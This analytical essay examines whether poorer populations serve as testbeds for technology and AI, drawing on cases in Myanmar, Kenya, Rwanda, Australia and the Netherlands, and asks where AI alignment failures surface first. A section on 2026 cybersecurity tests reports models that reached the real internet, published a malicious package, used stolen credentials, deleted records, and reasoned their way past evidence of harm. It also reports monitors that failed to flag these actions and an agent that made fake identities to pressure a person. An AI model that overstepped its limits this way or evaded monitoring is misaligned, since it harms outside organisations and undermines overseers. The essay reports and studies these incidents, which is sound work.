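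For many people in Myanmar in the 2010s, Facebook was practically the whole internet. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya in the years before the campaign, and that the company, now called Meta, owed them compensation.

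Facebook had very few people who could read what was spreading in Myanmar. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the company's reviewers could speak Burmese in early 2015, when the site already had millions of users there. Local civil society groups and researchers repeatedly warned the company, at least fifteen times according to the blog post that quotes the Tigrinya translations.

Users' complaints did not make up for the lack of staff. Facebook acknowledged in August 2018 that people rarely reported bad content in Burmese, and blamed its reporting tools, problems displaying Burmese fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. The low number of reports would have made the problem look small.

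In 2018, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in the country. The mission was more cautious than Amnesty about whether posts had led to violence, and called for an independent examination of how far they had. Many people also spread hatred of the Rohingya offline, and the army planned its own operations.

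Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough before that year to stop people from using the site to incite violence. By then it had hired about a hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers and removed the accounts of senior army officers. In reply to Amnesty's report, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable, had given data to UN investigators and took advice from local groups.

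The comparison with today's AI systems holds best for oversight. AI companies again have many users whose languages few of their staff speak, and again publish almost no figures by country or language. The comparison holds less well for how harm spreads. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a bad answer doesn't automatically reach a crowd, whereas Facebook's ranking system could push the same post to millions.

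That privacy also makes a chatbot's failures harder for outsiders to see. Activists in Myanmar could collect hateful posts and send them to the company because the posts were public. Outsiders can't do the same with chatbot conversations unless users share them.

Developers today have a tool that Facebook lacked in 2015. GPT-OSS 20B caught about 80% of the harmful Burmese prompts in the Southeast Asian test, so a company with few Burmese speakers could at least use such a model to choose which conversations they read first.

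## Are poorer populations used as testbeds?

In Myanmar, Facebook neglected users whose posts hardly any of its staff could read. People who call a population a testbed usually mean that a company deliberately tries out a system on people whose complaints will do it little harm. Four tests help distinguish this from neglect.

- Unknown performance: people use a system, or it makes decisions about them, before anyone knows how well it works for them.
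- Unequal exposure: they get it earlier than people elsewhere, or with fewer protections.
- No consent or redress: nobody asked them properly, and they can't get mistakes put right.
- Benefits elsewhere: what the company learns mainly helps other people.

A case that meets only one of these tests may be unremarkable, but the accusation becomes serious when several apply at once. New systems nearly always have unknown performance somewhere, and Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital alert system, was already in wide use when its audit was published. Lenders everywhere learn from bad loans, although the harm is unusually great for a Nairobi borrower who is blacklisted over a tiny first loan.

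### Facebook's split news feed

On 19 October 2017, Facebook changed its news feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. The main feed now showed only friends' posts and sponsored content, as Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017) describes. Posts from news outlets, charities and political parties that users followed moved to a separate "Explore Feed", opened with a button, unless the page's owner paid to promote them. Facebook was testing a rule about which posts its ranking software could show, not a new model.

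Far fewer people saw and responded to these pages. Global Voices reported that small businesses, non-governmental organisations and political groups suffered most because they couldn't afford advertisements. Nieman Lab called the drop in reach for most news organisations in the six countries "precipitous".

Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, explained within days that Facebook wanted to learn whether people preferred separate places for personal and public posts. He said the company had no plans to extend the test, the Tribune reported. Facebook ended it on 1 March 2018, after a little over four months. "People don't want two separate feeds," Mosseri wrote (quoted in Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). He also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to reach and that Facebook hadn't communicated it clearly (News First, 2018,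 *Facebook ends Explore Feed trial*).

This case fits the description of a testbed fairly well. Nobody knew how the change would work, most other countries had a different version of Explore, and a small newspaper could escape the test only by buying advertisements. Users everywhere benefited from the result, because Facebook dropped the idea, but the harm from the test was limited to six countries.

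Poverty doesn't explain the choice of countries very well, though, since Slovakia is a high-income member of the European Union. All six are small markets, where a mistake would cost Facebook little revenue and attract little attention in the United States. Testing such a change on whole countries is also defensible. If Facebook had picked users at random within one country, each newspaper would have kept part of its audience in the main feed, and the company couldn't have seen how publishers responded to losing all of it. But that doesn't explain why Facebook chose Cambodia, since Denmark would have worked as well.

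### Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and check that each account belongs to a different living person. In return, people get a digital identity and some cryptocurrency, as Techpoint Africa explains. In Kenya in 2023, the tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings (50 dollars), according to the five civil society groups that took the companies behind the project to court.

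The companies argued that the groups had no standing to sue, that they should have gone to Kenya's data protection commissioner first, and that the project had submitted the required privacy risk assessment. In May 2025, the High Court of Kenya rejected all three arguments in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The judge found that the companies had processed iris and face scans without valid registration or a proper impact assessment, and had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. They had also told the commissioner that they would carry on despite a directive to restrict their work. According to the judgment, that directive was issued in June 2022, a year before the sign-ups that prompted the case.

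The judge also held that people's consent was invalid. Disclosures were vague, and operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on a user's behalf. The judgment describes the tokens as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". The vegetable seller would find 7,000 shillings hard to refuse, because it is more than the loan she needs to restock her stall. Paying volunteers can be ethical, and medical trials routinely do it, but an ethics committee normally checks that the payment won't lead people to ignore the risks. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) said the project had targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion.

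Worldcoin therefore clearly fails on consent. There was redress, though it came late. The court banned further collection on these terms and ordered the companies to delete the scans within seven days under the commissioner's supervision, and the commissioner later confirmed the deletion. The orders include no compensation. Individuals didn't have to sue, because the judge allowed groups to do so on their behalf.

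The evidence on unequal exposure is mixed. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that Worldcoin had recruited its early test users in 24 countries, 14 of them developing, and was using their scans to train its software. But the project also scanned people in Germany and Spain, where regulators intervened too. Nothing in the Kenyan judgment suggests that the Orb recognised Kenyans badly. The companies wanted Kenyans' data, and the danger was what might later happen to it.

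### Babylon's triage software in Rwanda

Babylon, a British company, began offering medical consultations by phone in Rwanda in 2016 under the name Babyl. In March 2020 it signed a ten-year partnership with the government. Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) presented the partnership as a way to reach people in remote areas. In December 2021, Babylon announced that call-centre nurses in Rwanda had begun using its AI triage software, which suggests questions to ask and helps decide where a patient should go next. The company said it had fully adapted the software to Rwanda's language, diseases and health system, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

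British patients had been using Babylon's technology for years by then, and its safety was disputed in Britain too. *Weighed in the Balances*, in the London Review of Books, reports that independent academics doubted the company's claim that its app was as accurate as a qualified family doctor. Babylon had also declined to give regulators evidence of the algorithm's safety, arguing that the app offered information, not advice. So Rwandans weren't the first to use the technology, and they had a nurse between them and the software, whereas British patients used the app directly.

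Later research found that Babyl's care was good. In *The Medium Matters*, Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025) sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to clinics and to the phone service, for 2,532 visits in total. Care by phone was better than care in person for respiratory infections and equally good for malaria. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, adds that phone clinicians asked at least 60% more questions in consultations that were 30% shorter. When actors with malaria symptoms asked for unnecessary antibiotics, in-person clinicians were 18 percentage points more likely than phone clinicians to prescribe the drugs. These results are for phone consultations as a whole and can't show whether the triage software helped, because nurses who used it weren't compared with nurses who didn't.

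The service stopped in September 2023, when it covered 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities. Babylon had lost 221 million dollars in 2022, and The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) described how the health ministry rushed to keep services running as the company failed. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), which draws on interviews and group discussions with 192 people, also points to several other problems, including poor integration with clinics and patients' difficulties with phones. But the interviews ended in January 2023, eight months before the shutdown, so they are better evidence of why some people didn't use Babyl than of why it closed.

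Rwandans came to depend on Babylon, a foreign company that could disappear, but they don't seem to have been its test subjects. Dependence is a different harm, and testing the software wouldn't have prevented it.

### Testing an AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised year treat most patients. In January 2025 it gave half of these officers AI Consult, which sends the notes they type to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark means the clinician must read a warning before continuing. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri said a yellow alert led her to check the heart of a baby she thought had a cold. She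 heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 106 clinicians, some with AI Consult and some without, across 39,849 patient visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

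The figures also suggest that care without the tool left much room for improvement. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that in visits without the tool, the reviewing doctors found a diagnostic error about a third of the time and a treatment error more than half the time. Because they were judging notes, some of these errors may be things a clinician did but never wrote down.

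OpenAI funded this study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors. A randomised trial that began four days after the study period ended is more independent because the Gates Foundation funded it, although Penda staff again took part. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, and experts judged each case.

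| | With AI Consult | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the two groups' patients were split differently between the clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while those without it saw 401 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the actual count was higher. The trial found no significant effect on patients' health.

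It did find that a Kenyan panel was more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases, which limited how much it could help patients. The panel thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

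Independent reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 deaths and hospital admissions to AI Consult, but that doesn't rule out rare harm. When an event happens to none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or one in 1,560 for 4,693 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, judging by Korom and colleagues' annual estimates, so harm at that rate would affect about 250 patients a year.

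Penda's patients encountered a system whose performance was partly unknown, but they had protections that Worldcoin's users lacked. Before the rollout, Penda had checked 100 cases from an earlier version and found no harmful advice. Kenyan authorities and an ethics committee approved the work, and Penda reviewed every report of patient harm. In the randomised trial, patients gave written consent before they saw a clinician.

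Consent was looser in the earlier study, which relied on Penda's general consent form. About 22% of eligible patients hadn't agreed to it. The researchers left them out of the analysis, but clinicians who had AI Consult presumably used it for those patients too. It isn't yet clear whether people in Nairobi will benefit most from the results. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, says he is working to bring the tool to health systems worldwide.

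### Business advice that hurt the weaker firms

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help people run small businesses in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and cybercafes. Half, chosen at random, got a business adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got a standard business guide. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year, so the sample wasn't typical of Kenya's market traders.

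The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much businesses normally differ. They had decided in advance to analyse weaker and stronger businesses separately, splitting them at the median of earlier performance.

| Group | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Roughly equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
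| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | no clear change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | almost 10% less profit or revenue |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | about 15% more |

The evidence for the loss is better than the evidence for the gain, since the interval for stronger businesses includes zero. The two groups did differ significantly, though. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, presents the 15% gain without the caveat that the interval includes zero.

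In 2024, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they had asked about harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, instead finds that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often cut their prices or bought advertising, which cost them money without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Because the researchers revised their explanation after looking at the same data, the newer one also needs to be tested on new data.

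Nobody would have found the harm without a control group, because profits rise and fall for many reasons. Owners who were doing unusually badly at the start tend to recover somewhat anyway, and those doing unusually well tend to slip back. The table uses invented monthly profits, in shillings, with effects the same size as in the trial.

| | Before | After, with the guide | After, with the AI adviser |
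| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker business | 10,000 | 13,000 | 11,700 |
| Stronger business | 40,000 | 38,000 | 43,700 |

The AI adviser cost the weaker business 1,300 shillings a month, a loss that shows up only in comparison with a similar business whose owner had the guide. Someone who followed only the AI users would see the weaker business grow by 17% and the stronger one by 9%, and would conclude that the adviser helps everyone, and struggling businesses most. The weaker owner couldn't see the loss either, because she would know only that her profits had risen.

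Monitoring the conversations wouldn't have helped much, since the stronger and weaker halves received similar advice and "lower your prices" isn't an obviously bad suggestion. A control group alone wouldn't have been enough either, because the average effect was close to zero. The researchers found the loss only because they also looked at the weaker half separately.

These owners also tested a system with unknown performance, and the weaker ones were worse off for it. But the owners had volunteered, the University of California, Berkeley, had approved the study, and the researchers measured and published the results. A company that released the same adviser to every Kenyan on WhatsApp could have caused the same loss on a far larger scale without learning of it.

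### Rich countries often get new products first

Americans are often the first to try frontier AI products. Google put AI-written summaries at the top of search results across the United States in May 2024, and within days users were sharing one that recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, only to Americans who paid $200 a month. OpenAI launched a cheaper ChatGPT subscription in India first, but that launch tested pricing more than new capabilities.

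Companies usually try these products out on Americans before releasing them to Kenyans and Indonesians, which is evidence against the unequal-exposure part of the testbed claim. This pattern gives Kenyans and Indonesians some protection against general faults, but little against faults that appear only in Swahili or Javanese. It resembles the neglect in Myanmar more than it resembles an experiment.

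Rich countries have also harmed poor people with automated systems. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with annual tax data and demanded money from people who seemed to have under-reported their income. The software often divided a year's earnings evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earned 1,300 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign her an income of 650 dollars in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculate a debt she didn't owe. She then had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

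A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.73 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023, the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would be unlawful unless the law changed.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Officials often demanded that parents repay the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a minor mistake on a form. They used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate, and Amnesty International found in 2021 that it gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

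Australia and the Netherlands each had a free press, working courts and a well-funded state, but for several years none of these protected people on low incomes. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that, more generally, the AI harms it documents in the Global South also reach marginalised communities in Europe and North America, and that what matters is who has the power to raise the alarm and get redress. One of its examples is software used in American healthcare that cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

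### Does poverty predict exposure better than geography?

| Case | Unknown performance | Unequal exposure | No consent or redress | Benefits elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's split feed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Privacy risks not properly assessed | Partly | Consent invalid, redress late | Mostly |
| Babylon in Rwanda | Disputed | No, Britain came first | Unclear | No |
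| AI Consult trial | Partly | No sign of it | No | Depends on later use |
| Business adviser trial | Yes | No sign of it | No | Yes, for the weaker half |
| Robodebt | No, lawyers had warned | Yes, for benefit claimants | Yes, for years | Nobody was trying to learn |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes | Yes, for benefit claimants | Yes, for years | Nobody was trying to learn |

Facebook's split feed and Worldcoin come closest to meeting all four criteria. The two welfare scandals did far more damage, but "testbed" describes them badly. Someone who runs a test wants to know the result, whereas Australian officials kept their scheme going for years after people began complaining that the debts were wrong.

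The people harmed in most of these cases had little power to refuse and little chance of being heard. A parent who needs childcare benefits can't choose another tax authority, and a Cambodian charity couldn't move its supporters off Facebook. Poverty and weak redress seem to explain this pattern better than geography does. But these are only the cases that someone exposed, so they can't show how common such harm is in each country. A fair comparison would need a random sample of automated systems from rich and poor countries, with information on who they affect, what testing came first and how people can appeal, but no such sample exists.

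Geography also matters independently of wealth. The Carnegie Endowment describes how Tanzania's government wanted software to help it decide which roads to repair, but the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and didn't work on partly paved dirt ones. Rich and poor Tanzanians drive on the same roads. Similarly, a wealthy Hausa speaker gets the same Hausa chatbot as everyone else, though she can more easily pay a doctor to check its advice.

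### The cost of waiting

Requiring full testing before release can also hurt people, because patients go without a useful tool in the meantime. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. They also cite research finding that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For these patients, the alternative to an imperfect tool is often an overworked clinician with nobody to consult. Korom and colleagues estimate that, at Penda alone, AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

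A trial large enough to give a clear answer could also finish too late to be useful. Mateen estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful effect on treatment failures. The Nairobi trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 86 days. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and GPT-4o would be long out of date by then.

But fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Across 400,000 visits a year, that would be 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The case against delay looks good here because the possible benefit is much larger than the likely harm and the cost is four cents per patient.

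The same argument would have led to a bad decision about the business adviser. A low-cost mentor for people who can't afford a consultant sounds just as urgent as help for an overworked clinician, but rushing its release would have reduced the incomes of the people it was meant to help most. Before the trial, nobody could have known which tool was safer to release quickly.

Penda's rollout shows that a provider can start by giving a tool to only some of its staff. It gave AI Consult to half its clinicians at random, so some patients could benefit at once while the others provided a comparison. It also ran the software silently for the clinicians without access, recording the warnings they would have seen. A lender or a ministry could run a new scoring model silently in the same way before letting it decide anything. Silent running reveals bad advice without exposing anyone to it, but it can't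 show how people will use the advice, and Kenya's weaker businesses lost money through how they used the advice they got.

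## Where will alignment failures surface first?

Few deployments are studied as the AI business adviser was in the Kenyan trial. Most failures surface only when someone happens to report them, and the first report may not come from the most dangerous place.

### How the safer place can report first

The arithmetic behind the gaps in incident databases also works month by month, and then it gives the expected wait for a first report:

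reported failures per month = uses per month × failures per use × chance that someone recognises and reports a failure

A hypothetical chatbot is used in two settings. Setting A might be English speakers in the United States, and setting B might be Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses per month | 10 million | 1 million |
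| Failures per 10,000 uses | 1 | 4 |
| Failures per month | 1,000 | 400 |
| Chance that someone reports a failure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reports per month | 10 | 0.2 |
| Average wait for the first report | 3 days | 5 months |

The chatbot is four times as dangerous per use in B, but A will almost certainly report first. If reports arrive at random and at a steady rate, each setting's chance of producing the first one equals its share of all reports:

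P(A reports first) = 10 ÷ (10 + 0.2) = 98%

On average, about 2,000 failures happen in B for every report that comes out of it, compared with 100 in A.

The calculation assumes that both settings start using the chatbot on the same day, that the fault can occur in both, that reports don't influence one another, and that one report is enough to start an investigation. B's position is worse if more reports are needed. Five reports would take about two weeks to come in from A and about two years from B.

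Other changes can reverse the result. Any one of these would make B likelier than A to report first:

- People in B report more than 1 in 40 failures, fifty times the original share.
- The fault is more than 200 times as common per use in B as in A.
- People in B start using the chatbot more than about three and a half months before people in A.

A fault that exists only in Hausa easily meets the 200-fold condition, because users in A will never encounter it.

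### Agents that break out of their tests

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to retrieve secret data from a target machine. They switch off the safeguards that block hacking in released products so the test shows the model's full ability. In 2026, models in tests of hacking skills got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

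The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents with Claude models. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an error in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get an address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

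Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same incident, it usually continued.

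In July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now sees two forms of misalignment in the incidents: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

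The incidents count as alignment failures because nobody had intended an attack on real companies, even though a configuration error made the incidents possible. The models didn't violate an explicit instruction, since the prompts never specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

Similar incidents at other developers became public within two months.

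| Made public in 2026 | What had happened |
| --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models |
| 30 July | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute |
| 6 August | A Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service |
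| September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target in January |
| September | Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May |

The incidents are related. Irregular, a San Francisco security firm, ran the Meta test and linked the episode to the problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026). Irregular also ran the Google test, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

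The UK incident had a different cause, because the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. In one case, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

### Why the laboratories found them

The failure rate depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the UK tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

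That is about one run in five, nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two figures measure slightly different things, and Anthropic's covers several models. But most of the difference probably comes from internet access, since the model presumably never got online in most of Anthropic's runs.

Anthropic could also search its records in a way that few clinics or lenders could. After finding the fourth incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe as the four it already knew about.

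Complete records don't help until someone searches them, though. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and the first search missed it because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. In the model's terms, the chance of a report was close to zero until a competitor's announcement raised it.

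Automated monitoring might not have done better. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

A developer may also know about a failure long before outsiders do. Google confirmed the May break-ins only in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, and TechSpot writes that the company had kept them quiet for months. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. Anyone who ranked developers by their disclosures in August would have placed Google too high.

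These incidents show that agents exceeded their instructions in laboratories and testing institutes, but not that they do so less often elsewhere. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. That is plausible for hacking, but this reasoning applies less to an agent that deletes a customer's records to finish an office task. Deleting records takes no hacking skills and may leave a log that nobody reads.

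### Chatbots and vulnerable users

When a chatbot harms someone in distress, the evidence is usually in that person's private conversations. The developer may have the text but not know what happened to the user afterwards.

Many of the best-known allegations that chatbots harmed their users have surfaced in American courts. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicide and that its safeguards were inadequate. These are allegations, and a complaint can't establish how often a chatbot fails.

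One of these cases shows how a private conversation can reach a court. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. OpenAI denies liability for his death but announced stronger protections for teenagers after the lawsuit.

The parents could read the conversations, find a lawyer and sue in the state where OpenAI is based. American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of any award, so a family needn't pay upfront. A family in Lagos whose son had confided in ChatGPT in Yoruba would find most of these steps harder.

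People outside the United States must also be talking to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the 100 million weekly users that Altman reported for India would be about 150,000 people a week. Such a conversation is a failure only if the chatbot responds badly. But unless it responds much better in India than in the United States, similar harm is probably happening there too.

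The American lawsuits are therefore better evidence of where families can sue than of where chatbots do the most harm. They also provide little evidence of failures specific to Hindi or Yoruba.

### Scores with a poor target

A scoring system built on a poor target fits the model less well, because a single complaint seldom exposes the fault. The chance that it surfaces depends mostly on whether someone with access to the records compares many cases.

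People caught up in Australia's Robodebt scheme received demands for money that they knew were wrong, and they could eventually take the government to court. A family whose child got a misleadingly low score from the South American child-welfare system had nothing comparable to dispute. The public learned that the system's target was poorly chosen only years after the auditors did.

People in a poorer country can also be the first to raise an alarm, as digital lending in Kenya shows. Complaints about costs and debt collection helped lead to licensing for digital lenders there. Borrowers could see these harms for themselves, and small loans scored on phone records are presumably much more common in Kenya than in countries where most people have a credit file. However, the complaints were mainly about the lenders' behavior rather than their models' predictions.

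A study is more likely than complaints to prove that a lender's model systematically approves harmful loans or refuses good borrowers. Kenya and Nigeria are good candidates for where this proof will surface, because loans approved by models are common in both countries and a Nigerian lender has already let researchers approve applicants at random.

### The case for the weakest safeguards

Many people who work on AI in poorer countries argue that the industry is looking for danger in the wrong place. Chandran's Rest of World article, *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), starts with the alarm over models that escaped their tests, then turns to users whose languages and institutions safety teams neglect. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026) summarises Chandran's argument that two people can use the same product and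 get very different protection simply because they speak different languages.

Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa told Chandran, in an interview quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, that large technology firms concentrate on risks such as deception, autonomous behaviour and cyberattacks. She said they pay little attention to discrimination, language failures or whether people can get redress. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) challenges the UN Secretary-General's hope that safety will travel with the technology once countries align their tests. She argues that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

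In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, the computer scientist Aditya Vashistha (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. At an event described in *The Great AI Divide* (Chandran, 2026), he said that many safety benchmarks don't account for discrimination against disabled people, and that most countries in the Global South have no preference datasets, the collections of human judgments that developers use to train reward models.

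How people use AI may make the resulting failures worse. Popken and Raman argue that more complex and valuable tasks, which they found more often in the Global South, can make harm both more likely and more severe. At the February 2026 launch of a research network, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, similarly warned that systems are spreading quickly in critical sectors where institutions have little capacity (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

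This is a strong argument about where people get hurt. But if weak institutions also suppress reports of harm, as the incident databases suggest they often do, it doesn't predict where failures will surface. Chandran and Vashistha's main concern doesn't depend on whether harms are reported, since people are hurt either way.

### The case for the most capable agents

Others expect the first serious failures where the most capable models have the most freedom to act. For now, that mainly means AI laboratories and technology firms in rich countries. Developers run new models internally before releasing them to customers, and may give them tools, difficult tasks and many hours to work. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A chatbot that answers one question about fertiliser has far less opportunity to pursue a goal in an unintended way.

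Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and argues that misaligned systems could do more extreme harm as they become more capable. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. A clinic or ministry with far less expertise would be even less likely to find such a problem by testing, although it would probably also give the model fewer chances to misbehave.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to the attention given to laboratory leaders' warnings. They argue that risk isn't simply an objective property of models, because people choose what to name, measure and address. The evidence from 2026 also reflects such choices. Laboratories found agents exceeding their instructions partly because they searched hundreds of millions of records for that behaviour, while nobody has searched for mistranslated discharge notes on a similar scale.

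The two views also overlap. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, accept that companies build highly capable AI mainly in the Global North, but expect its effects to fall disproportionately on countries with weak institutions. Brookings also expects the risks to fall hardest on states with fewer resources to absorb shocks. For example, a malicious package uploaded during a test in California could reach a small firm in Nairobi with no security staff. The failure would then begin and surface in a rich country but do some of its worst damage in a poorer one.

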